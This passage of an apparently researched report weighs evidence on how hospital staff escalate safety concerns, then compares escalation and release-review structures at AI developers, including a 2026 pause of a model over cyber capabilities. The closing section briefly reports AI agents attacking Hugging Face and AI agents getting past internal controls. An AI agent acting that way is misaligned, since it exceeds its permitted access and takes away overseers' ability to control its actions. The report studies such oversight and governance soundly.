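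The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, though it does make a large one unlikely. If the workshop had raised the share of people who spoke up from 50% to 70%, the trial would have had only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. The participants were also experienced specialists, whose habits may be harder to change in 50 minutes than those of trainees.

Their comments afterwards suggest another reason. The hurdle they mentioned most often was uncertainty about the issue itself, and others included respect for the colleague's experience and the repercussions they expected. A short workshop can teach someone what to say, but it does little to settle whether they are right or to change how the surgeon will react. Participants also said that having a formula for speaking up helped. It may have helped some of them, but the group that had just learned one did no better.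 Raemer and colleagues concluded that education alone was ineffective for these doctors.

Reviews don't settle whether speaking-up training works. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* found in 2014 that training could improve speaking-up behaviour, but it predates the trial by Raemer and colleagues. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, noted a "dearth of research" on ways to improve psychological safety and related behaviour. Longer programmes may do better than a single workshop. Walther (2022) reported that attitudes generally improved after a programme that combined online learning with simulation, and that staff perceived more speaking up than a benchmark would predict. But these results are staff's impressions of themselves and their colleagues, given by people who had just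 taken a course on speaking up and knew which answers the organisers hoped for.

Researchers have recently moved some of this training into virtual reality. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (2025) tested it on new nurses without randomly assigning them, and *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety* (2025) tested it on nursing students. Headsets may make practice cheaper and easier to repeat, but new nurses and students have the least power to make a doctor listen. *Courageous leadership and nurses' speaking-up' behavior*, a 2026 survey of nurses, warns that better psychological safety alone might not produce more speaking up, and recommends combining it with explicit reporting routes, protection from retaliation and prompt responses to concerns. The nurses were surveyed only once, so the study can't show that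 the combination works.

### Team training in veterans' hospitals

Training only one profession doesn't change how the others behave, including the people who have to listen to concerns. The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs a national network of hospitals, instead closed operating theatres for a day to train surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians together. They learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing afterwards. Each hospital prepared for two months before the training and received quarterly coaching calls for a year after it.

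*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received the programme with 34 that were still waiting. In the trained hospitals, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in a year, from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations. In the untrained hospitals they fell by 7%, from 15 to 14, which could be chance. For each extra quarter a hospital had been in the programme, deaths fell by about another 0.5 per 1,000. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) found that complications fell as well.

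These results are encouraging because they concern deaths and include a comparison group. The main worry is that the trained hospitals started out worse and both groups ended at the same rate. Hospitals tend to improve after an unusually bad year even if nobody intervenes. Regional directors also chose training dates partly by how ready their hospitals were, so the order wasn't random. Neily and colleagues tried to correct for these problems by comparing hospitals with similar starting points, and death rates still fell about 50% more in the trained ones. This method can account for differences they had measured, such as size and earlier death rates, but not for unmeasured ones, such as a more energetic chief of surgery.

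If the programme saved lives, it may have done so by helping staff with the first of the six steps, noticing the problem, rather than by making them braver. Surgical teams described briefings in which they discovered that a patient was taking blood thinners or that equipment was missing. Nobody had to confront a surgeon in these cases. In final interviews, 35 of the 74 hospitals reported better communication among theatre staff, and 49 reported better efficiency.

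### Checklists before surgery

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and creates three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. At the second pause, everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the likely blood loss, the anaesthesia staff mention any concerns about the patient, and the nurses confirm that the instruments are sterile and raise any other concerns. This lets nurses raise concerns without having to interrupt the surgeon. The introductions may help too, because clinicians find it easier to speak up to people they know.

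Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Manila and a district hospital in Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% of about 3,700 patients before the checklist to 0.8% of about 4,000 after it, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Thousands of hospitals soon adopted it. Ontario then began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined more than 200,000 operations in 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, not a significant change, and complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

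The Ontario checklists may have saved lives, even though the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. If the fall was real, it would amount to about 60 fewer deaths in three months. Urbach and colleagues estimated that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%. That range includes a worthwhile benefit, but nothing close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

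The hospitals' starting points probably explain part of the difference. Deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four hospitals in richer countries, which could be chance, and from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four in poorer countries. One of the poorer hospitals had been giving antibiotics at the right time to only 30% of the patients who needed them. With the checklist, that rose to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. A hospital that already gives antibiotics on time can't make that gain. The gain also doesn't obviously depend on anyone speaking up. Haynes and colleagues couldn't measure how often the teams held the introductions and briefings, so nobody knows how much of the benefit came from conversation.

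The Ontario hospitals may also have used the checklist differently from the original eight. Each of the eight had a local leader for the project, support from management and a visit from the researchers. Ontario required no formal team training, and its hospitals reported their own compliance, which was never below 98% after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard didn't believe such figures (his editorial on the Ontario results appears in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully for only 39% of operations. If a hospital has to publish how often it completes a form, the easiest way to improve the figure is to tick the boxes without doing the checks, and the same would be true of a launch form at an AI developer.

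Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, and staff may take more care when they know they are being studied. Urbach and colleagues also used a before-and-after design, but they covered nearly all the province's surgical hospitals, which avoids the risk that only successes get published. They compared operations in a three-month period before the checklist was introduced with those in a three-month period that began three months after. Teams' habits may not have changed by then, although longer and shorter periods gave similar results.

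In the subtitle of a later article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues asked whether the checklists were "Overpromised or Underdelivered". They were probably both. The first study made the checklist look more effective than it would be in an ordinary, fairly safe hospital, and the Ontario study tested an order to report checklist use more than the conversation the checklist is supposed to start. In 2015 Haugen and colleagues reported a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals in which complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. So the checklist can reduce harm in a rich country if staff use it properly, though its effect on deaths there is still uncertain.

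### Michigan and the English attempt to repeat it

The best-known safety programme in intensive care combined a checklist with several other changes. Peter Pronovost and colleagues worked with more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins. Doctors had to follow five steps, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, and a nurse who saw a doctor skip one could stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. This gave nurses new power as well as encouragement to speak up. The units also received regular figures on their infections. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, according to the 2006 result quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery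 safer in Ontario?*

England then tried to repeat this in more than 200 intensive care units, in a programme called Matching Michigan. Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 that infections in adult units had fallen from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months. But infections were already falling before units were trained, and they fell no faster afterwards. Over the same period, there was also a fall in infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care, which the programme could hardly have caused. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections, which England had been fighting for years with other campaigns.

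The English result also casts some doubt on the Michigan result, which had no comparison group either. Infections in Michigan started much higher and fell very fast, so a background trend is less likely to explain the whole drop, but it could explain some of it.

*Explaining Michigan*, a 2011 article by Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, attributes only a small part of the programme's success to the checklist. It argues that units joined partly because others were joining, and that they formed a network whose members cared what the others thought. Staff came to see infections as preventable instead of an unavoidable result of intensive care, and infection figures put pressure on units that lagged behind. The programme's leaders were also willing to be tough when persuasion failed. The account is plausible, but Pronovost co-wrote it, and an explanation worked out after a success can't show which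 ingredients were necessary. Dixon-Woods and colleagues later found that many staff in the English programme saw it as imposed on them by the government.

### Harm, behaviour and confidence

The results look quite different when sorted by what the researchers measured:

| Measure | Tool and study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and attitudes | Version of SBAR, Norwegian survey | 95% of nurses thought care was better and safer |
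| Opinions and attitudes | Speaking-up programme, Walther | Attitudes and perceived speaking up improved |
| Behaviour in a simulation | Two-challenge rule, Pian-Smith and colleagues | Trainees spoke up more to other doctors |
| Behaviour in a simulation | Workshop, Raemer and colleagues | No significant difference |
| Harm to patients | SBAR-style checklist, German trial | No significant difference |
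| Harm to patients | I-PASS, nine training programmes | Preventable harm fell by about 30% |
| Harm to patients | Team training, Neily and colleagues | Deaths fell 18% with training and 7% without |
| Harm to patients | Surgical checklist, Haynes and colleagues | Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Harm to patients | Surgical checklists, Urbach and colleagues | No significant change in deaths |
| Harm to patients | Catheter programme, Michigan and England | Infections fell in both, but in England they were already falling |

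The studies that look most closely at speaking up measured only what people said in a simulation or on a questionnaire. The studies that found less harm tested packages that combined speaking up with many other measures, including antibiotics, equipment checks, coaching and infection figures. Even if all the favourable results are genuine, they don't show that any patient survived because a nurse challenged a surgeon.

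Hardly any of these researchers recorded what the surgeon or senior doctor did after being challenged. That is an odd omission, since many clinicians say they stay silent because speaking up changes nothing.

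## Do escalation routes that bypass the hierarchy work?

A nurse who has challenged a surgeon twice without success needs someone else to call. Many hospitals now let junior staff summon an independent team, or a senior person from outside the ward, without asking the doctor in charge or convincing them that something is wrong. Whereas training and scripts are meant to make one particular listener pay attention, a bypass adds a second listener, which gives the concern another chance at the fourth and fifth of the six steps.

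A bypass works only if the nurse knows about it and decides to use it, somebody answers, and that person has the skill and authority to change the patient's treatment. Bypass routes differ a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

### The MERIT trial

Rapid response teams, which Australian hospitals call medical emergency teams, are the best-studied bypass. The main randomised test is the Medical Early Response Intervention and Therapy (MERIT) study, which Ken Hillman and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2005. They randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and the other 11 to carry on as before.

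Staff in the 12 hospitals learned to call the team if a patient's airway was under threat, if the patient was breathing fewer than 5 or more than 36 times a minute, or if the pulse was below 40 or above 140. They were also to call for very low blood pressure, a sudden loss of alertness or repeated seizures. Staff could also call about any patient they were seriously worried about, even if all the measurements were normal.

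The researchers recorded what happened in all 23 hospitals for two months, spent four months educating staff in the 12, and then ran the new system for six months, according to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, a later analysis of the same data. They did not publicise the study in the control hospitals, which agreed to leave their cardiac arrest teams unchanged. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care among general ward patients. Arrests and deaths did not count if the patient already had an order not to be resuscitated.

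Staff did use the new route, making 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with a team, against 3.1 in the control hospitals. But the main outcome hardly differed, at 5.3 events per 1,000 admissions with a team and 5.9 without. If the teams had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the three events differed significantly on its own either.

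Part of the reason may be that staff often didn't call. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%, even though they had a written rule, months of preparation and explicit permission to go over the doctor's head. Ward staff's reasons for not calling, such as angry doctors and dismissive teams, evidently still applied after the rules changed.

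A low call rate limits what even an excellent team can achieve. Suppose a team prevents half of the bad outcomes among the patients it sees in time, but staff call it for only 30% of those who need it. Bad outcomes would then fall by 15%. MERIT could easily have missed an effect of that size. It covered many patients, but the researchers randomised hospitals, and 23 hospitals is a small sample when rates of cardiac arrest and death vary so much between them.

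The control hospitals make the trial valuable. In the 23 hospitals combined, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell significantly between the first two months and the last six. If Hillman and colleagues had studied only the hospitals with a team, they might well have reported that the teams saved lives.

### Why reviews of rapid response teams disagree

Later reviews have reached different conclusions. Paul Chan and colleagues pooled 18 studies in 2010 and found about a third fewer cardiac arrests outside intensive care among adults, but no clear fall in hospital deaths. In 2015 Ritesh Maharaj and colleagues pooled 29 studies and also found about 13% fewer deaths among adults. According to *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome*, reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation known for strict reviews of medical evidence, accepted only two randomised trials from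 nearly 5,000 potentially relevant studies and called the evidence inconclusive. A Cochrane update in 2021 included more studies and found, with low certainty, little or no difference in deaths.

These reviewers disagree mostly because they accepted different kinds of studies. Most research on the teams compares outcomes before and after a team is introduced, and some of it reports large benefits. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care*, a review of the early research, describes a hospital where cardiac arrests fell by 65% and inpatient deaths by 25% after a team started work. It also lists several studies with neutral or negative results. Reviewers who include before-and-after studies like the hospital's will find a benefit, but patients' survival was improving anyway, so almost any change hospitals made at the time would have seemed to help.

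Some of the non-randomised studies deserve more weight because they include comparison hospitals. In Montpellier, France, one of four hospitals in a regional centre introduced a team in 2012. Unexpected deaths at that hospital fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000 admissions, with no significant change in the other three, according to an abstract from the *French Intensive Care Society, International congress* (2016). This is decent evidence, although a single hospital can improve for many reasons. Researchers also use the term "unexpected death" loosely. The French rate was about twenty times the rate in MERIT, far too large a gap to reflect the quality of care. The French study excluded short stays and probably also counted deaths differently.

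The choice of outcome can also make a team look better or worse than it is. When a team visits a dying patient, it may conclude that resuscitation would be pointless and arrange an order against it. If the patient then dies, the death doesn't count as a cardiac arrest or an unexpected death. The order may be much kinder to the patient, but it lowers the arrest rate without saving anyone, which might explain part of the gap between arrests and deaths in Chan's review. MERIT's outcome can also make a team look worse, because the trial would count a patient as an unplanned admission even if the team spotted that she was sick and sent her to intensive care in time.

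Hospitals also differ in how often they call their teams. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* found that fewer surgical patients died in the long term after one hospital introduced a team. The hospital spent 12 months preparing its staff and had 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, compared with four months and 8.7 calls in MERIT. These rates exaggerate the difference, because people who have just had major surgery need more emergency calls than the average patient. Still, a year of preparation may well get staff to call more often than four months does.

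The second randomised trial in the original Cochrane review, by Priestley and colleagues, tested a service that relied less on ward staff calling for help. Its nurses worked around the clock to teach and support ward staff and help care for sick patients. Hospital deaths fell. Nurses who are already on the ward can notice a deteriorating patient, and a junior colleague may find it easier to tell them about a worry than to make an emergency call. But this was one trial of a service with several parts, so it can't show which part mattered.

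Rapid response teams probably prevent some cardiac arrests and may prevent some deaths, but the evidence that they prevent deaths is much weaker than their popularity suggests.

### Martha's Rule

Rapid response teams were meant mainly for staff to call, but in England patients and their families can now call for help too. In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills injured her pancreas on a bicycle handlebar and developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at King's College Hospital in London. Her mother repeatedly warned staff that Martha was getting worse. An inquest found that Martha would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier (Blackwood, 2026, *Martha’s Rule and the perioperative team*).

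Martha's Rule has three parts. Staff must ask every inpatient at least once a day whether they feel better or worse, and act on the answer. Any member of staff who thinks nobody is responding to a deteriorating patient can ask a different team for an urgent review at any hour. Patients, relatives and carers can ask for the same review, usually by phoning an advertised number. The reviewers are typically critical care outreach staff, who do much the same work as a rapid response team. According to Blackwood, the National Health Service (NHS) standard contract requires all acute hospitals in England to have the three parts in place by 31 March 2027.

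People made more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, with a record 1,678 in the final month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the first 13,481:

| Caller | Calls | Related to acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
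| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 1,930 led to a change in treatment on the ward, such as a scan, oxygen or antibiotics, and 1,832 led only to advice. The remaining 574 were classed as "transfers of care", but only 200 of them, about one in 22 of the acute deterioration calls, led to a move to an intensive care or high-dependency unit. In another 203, the patient saw a specialist or moved to a specialist ward, and the rest went elsewhere. A few more calls may have led to intensive or high-dependency care, since hospitals can record several outcomes for a call and the breakdown uses only the main one.

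Calls that were not about deterioration could still be useful. More than a third of them involved another clinical problem, such as late medication or a delayed investigation, and a similar number were about poor communication. But they create work for a team meant to look for very sick patients. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous outreach nurse writes that a similar local service used to get five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried about a patient's condition. As the national scheme became better known, the team heard more complaints about problems such as waiting times. The nurse still values the scheme but wants hospitals to provide another route for those complaints.

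Hospitals had already recorded an early warning score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these cases (81%), the score was too low to trigger escalation by itself, yet 69% of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. This fits the evidence from the Mayo Clinic and Belgium that a worried person can notice things a score misses.

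In the other 439 cases the score was already high enough to require escalation, and 82% of the calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. A doctor may already have been on the way to some of these patients, but in other cases staff may not have acted on the score until a relative called.

NHS England warns that it publishes the data as management information and not to compare methods of escalation. The data show that people use the route and that the reviewing team often changes something, but without a comparison group they don't show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a patient starts antibiotics at three o'clock after her daughter calls. The ward doctor might have prescribed them at four, or not until the patient collapsed the next day. Both cases would be recorded as a change in treatment, but the daughter's call might have saved her mother's life only in the second.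 NHS England calls the scheme "lifesaving" in *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). That is plausible for some patients, but NHS England hasn't yet measured an effect on deaths.

England missed a chance to collect better evidence when it introduced the scheme in stages. The scheme began in 147 hospital sites that had volunteered, and reached the remaining acute sites about a year later. Hospitals that volunteer for a safety scheme may already be safer or improving faster, so a difference in deaths between the two groups might not be due to the rule. NHS England could have made a fair comparison if it had chosen the first group by lot, but that will be impossible once all acute hospitals have the rule.

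The NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes' *Martha’s Rule in Action* (2026) examined three NHS trusts (organisations that run hospitals), surveyed the public and reviewed earlier research, mainly to find out what helps or hinders the scheme. NIHR's *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation* will study patient outcomes, workload, costs and unintended consequences, although hospitals were not randomly assigned to the scheme. Without waiting for the results, the government extended the rule to maternity services in June 2026. It plans to have the rule in all accident and emergency departments by March 2028, after a pilot in seven trusts that received 69 calls in about half a year.

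Staff have used the scheme surprisingly little. In March 2026 they made 156 calls from the 216 sites that reported, less than one per site on average. Many nurses can already summon a rapid response team, so they may rarely need another number to call. Or they may be just as reluctant to use this route as the older ones. We can't tell from the national figures which explanation is right, because they don't include times when a worried nurse called nobody.

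### A list of people to phone

A team that responds to abnormal vital signs may be unable to help with a concern about a doctor's decision until the harm has begun. At a 691-bed hospital in New Jersey, a cardiologist prescribed the heart drug dofetilide to a patient whose heart tracing showed that the drug was unsafe. Nurses and pharmacists recognised the danger and objected emphatically, but the cardiologist insisted, and the patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm.

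In this case, the concern was simply overridden. The hospital's own investigators concluded that the root cause was that nurses had no precise way to escalate a concern in real time. The hospital then drew up a list of people, including its chief medical officer, whom nursing staff could phone one after another. All the heads of department backed the list.

*Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nursing staff about the list a year or more after it came in. Of the 128 people in the analysis, 89 had at some point worried that a doctor or other provider might harm a patient. More than half of those 89 had hesitated because they didn't know whom to contact beyond the provider and their own supervisor. Even staff with more than eight years at the hospital reported this problem, which assertiveness training would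 not have solved.

Although 88% said they would feel comfortable using the list, 47% said they weren't sure how to use it, and more than a third had never heard of it. Only 46% agreed that it had made them more confident about reporting concerns. The hospital had made the list unnecessarily hard to use by displaying it at nursing stations without the phone numbers, which only supervisors carried. One nurse wrote that she always worried about retaliation from the provider, but that her most recent challenge had brought none and had made her trust that provider more.

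Thirty-four people, or about 27% of the sample, said they had already used the list. This probably overstates its use, because only about 9% of some 1,400 eligible staff responded, and people who had used the list were probably more likely to answer a survey about it. If nobody else had used it, the true share would be about 2%. A fifth of the respondents were managers or assistant managers, who presumably find it easier to phone a chief medical officer. Sur and colleagues mostly worked at the hospital itself, and they collected no records of calls or of what the people on the list did when they answered. They describe the list as apparently "simple and effective", but a survey of opinions can't establish that it's effective.

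### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

The English health service also has a bypass for concerns of any kind. In 2015 Robert Francis, a barrister who had led the inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital, recommended that every trust appoint someone staff could approach in confidence. These Freedom to Speak Up Guardians listen to concerns, help staff raise them and report to senior managers. From 2016 a National Guardian's Office trained and guided them.

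The office counted about 7,000 cases brought to guardians in the year to March 2018 and about 32,000 in the year to March 2024. This rise could be a good sign or a bad one. Just under a fifth of the later cases involved patient safety or the quality of care, and about twice as many involved colleagues' inappropriate behaviour. Most of the 32,000 cases were not warnings about patients, although bullying can also make a hospital less safe.

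The NHS staff survey shows no matching improvement. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of staff who felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them stayed close to 62%, and the share who were confident that their organisation would address a concern stayed at about half. This doesn't prove that the guardians failed, because confidence might have fallen without them, especially after a pandemic. But if staff mostly stay silent because they think nothing will change, the scheme most needs to raise their confidence that concerns will be addressed.

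Aled Jones and colleagues evaluated the guardian role in a 2022 report and found that it differed enormously from one trust to another. Some guardians had proper time and support from their managers, while others fitted the work around another job. They studied how trusts had set up the role and did not assess whether it made patients safer. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended abolishing the National Guardian's Office as a separate body, and the government accepted this. Trusts were to keep their own guardians, but without an independent office to guide them and publish their figures in the same way.

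A guardian has much less power than a rapid response team, which can examine a patient and start treatment within minutes. A guardian has to persuade a manager to act, and that manager may be part of the problem. Guardians are probably better suited to dealing with a pattern of bad care than with an emergency.

### What gets people to call

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing escalation routes that differ in only one feature. Existing routes differ in too many ways for a comparison to show much about which features matter, but they provide some clues.

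Fixed criteria authorise staff to call, but MERIT suggests that they are not enough. They can also be too narrow. Under Martha's Rule, most deterioration calls with a recorded score concerned patients whose scores would not have triggered escalation, so a route that accepted only abnormal scores would have excluded those calls. The best arrangement is probably the one in MERIT's protocol, in which staff must call when they see certain signs and may also call because they are worried.

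An obligation to respond should also matter. A rapid response team has to come to the bedside, whereas a guardian may only be able to pass a concern on. This may help explain why so many NHS staff still doubt that anyone will address their concerns, but the staff survey covers every route for raising concerns, so this is only a guess.

Penalties for false alarms discourage people from calling, and the penalty can be as mild as a sarcastic remark from the team. Under Martha's Rule, 42% of the calls about deterioration led to advice and no other change. A hospital that treated those callers as nuisances would probably lose some of the other 58% of calls too. The outreach nurse's complaint about waiting-time calls is reasonable, and the nurse's remedy, a separate route for other problems, is much safer than making people nervous about calling.

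There is almost no evidence on feedback to the caller. NHS England records what happened to the patient but not whether anyone told the caller the outcome. This gap matters because feedback takes little effort and could correct the belief that speaking up achieves nothing. The New Jersey nurse who challenged a provider saw that no retaliation followed, and her colleagues could have learned from this too if they had heard about it.

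Knowing about the route also matters. A third of the nurses who answered in New Jersey had never heard of theirs after at least a year. *Patient and relative understanding of Martha's Rule* cites research in which trouble remembering the procedure made patients and families less likely to call. A hospital can fix this more easily than a surgeon's hostility, but it has to keep reminding people because staff leave and patients change every few days.

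Some hospitals now use software that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration and alerts the rapid response team automatically, so nobody has to decide to call. Nahass and colleagues evaluated this kind of software. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* that automatic alerts were associated with more visits from the team and fewer deaths among inpatients. This association doesn't prove that the alerts saved lives. But automatic alerts are a sensible response to MERIT, because they don't depend on staff who may be afraid of annoying the doctor. The software can only use what hospitals record, though, so a hospital that relied on it alone would miss a patient whose only warning sign is that they don't look right to a nurse.

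## Which escalation structures do AI developers have, and has any been measured?

AI developers have versions of many of these hospital routes, including fixed thresholds, anonymous reporting lines and, since 2026, outsiders who work temporarily inside the company. But the existence of a route doesn't show that people use it or that using it changes decisions. Martha's Rule has at least been followed by changes in patients' treatment, whereas for most routes at AI developers, people outside the company know only that the route exists.

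### Who reviews a release, and who can overrule them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the most severe dangers, such as a model that could contribute to the death or grave injury of thousands of people. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reviews the test results, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can also decide without the group. The leadership that the group advises also appoints its members, for a year at a time, and picks its chair.

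The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from executives and review their decisions, which the board can reverse. OpenAI (2025) wrote in February that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one. By the strict test in *Who Can Say No?*, the board has the power to stop a model, but the advisory group does not. However, a board depends largely on executives for its information, as Bristol's chief executive depended on the senior surgeon.

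Under the framework, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. A tester can therefore find out whether her finding reached the group.

Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company would also set up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders to work closely with its teams. Their expertise may well be valuable, but the council is another group that can only make recommendations.

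Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive shared the main decisions with a Responsible Scaling Officer, and staff could report breaches to that officer anonymously. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its board. Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council as well as its Launch Review forum. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the trust and the council could both receive independent reports on whether their company keeps its promises.

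### How the companies compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, transparency and risk culture, which includes whether staff can speak up. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would have scored 75%. Doing the same for risk analysis would have scored only 39%. Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by adopting existing practices, but some of the science of measuring AI risk doesn't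 exist yet.

Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive dedicated to risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25%, and the other eight companies, including Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies did not make clear who had the final say or a veto, though OpenAI does state that its chief executive decides.

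These scores rate documents, so a company with an excellent framework would score well even if its staff were afraid to raise concerns. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The scores are also partly out of date because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued 2026 versions of their frameworks. OpenAI still uses its April 2025 version, though eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another. OpenAI (2026) also published a second framework in May, written to meet Californian and European law.

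That document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers smaller disasters, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It includes harmful manipulation as a risk, a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the older framework, but OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory. The company lists escalation by employees among the ways it may learn of a safety incident. It also promises to show the board's safety committee important changes to the framework and to publish them with its reasons within 30 days. This would partly address a complaint by Stelling and colleagues that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

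### The August 2026 pause

A threshold fixed in advance can license a safety tester to escalate, as an early warning score does for a nurse. OpenAI uses two levels. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs strong safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal.

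OpenAI first applied the Critical level to Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra:

- After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted some uses of its models in research and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.
- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from internal tests and experts' assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
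- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold.
- On 28 August it restarted that run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

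Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its cyber capabilities. It is the best evidence so far that a threshold at an AI developer can affect what the company does. OpenAI chose caution before it was sure, whereas in April 2025, when it was unsure about the flattering GPT-4o update, it chose to launch.

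OpenAI told Axios that its framework required the slowdown (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That is probably true of the security work on Astra, but the two-week training pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have tightened security that month even without a threshold. The rule is also weaker than the phrase "halt development" suggests, because OpenAI sets the standard for Critical safeguards, decides when it has met that standard, and can meanwhile continue work that satisfies its new controls. For Astra, 25 days passed between the first announcement and the judgment that the model was ready for release.

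OpenAI did not say in any of its three announcements who recommended the pause or whether anyone opposed it. The warning came from tests the company had planned, so the case shows little about what happens when one employee has a worry that no test confirms. Such tests also need people to run them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, just before the pause. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

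Companies can also change their thresholds. OpenAI allows itself to require weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta also defines acceptable risk partly by what other companies have released. Adjusting to competitors is reasonable for one company, since holding back a model achieves less if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company does this, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

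Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example in August. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That assurance looks optimistic, because *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites both Anthropic and OpenAI in its account of recent incidents in which AI agents got past internal controls.

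### An alarm that stops the work

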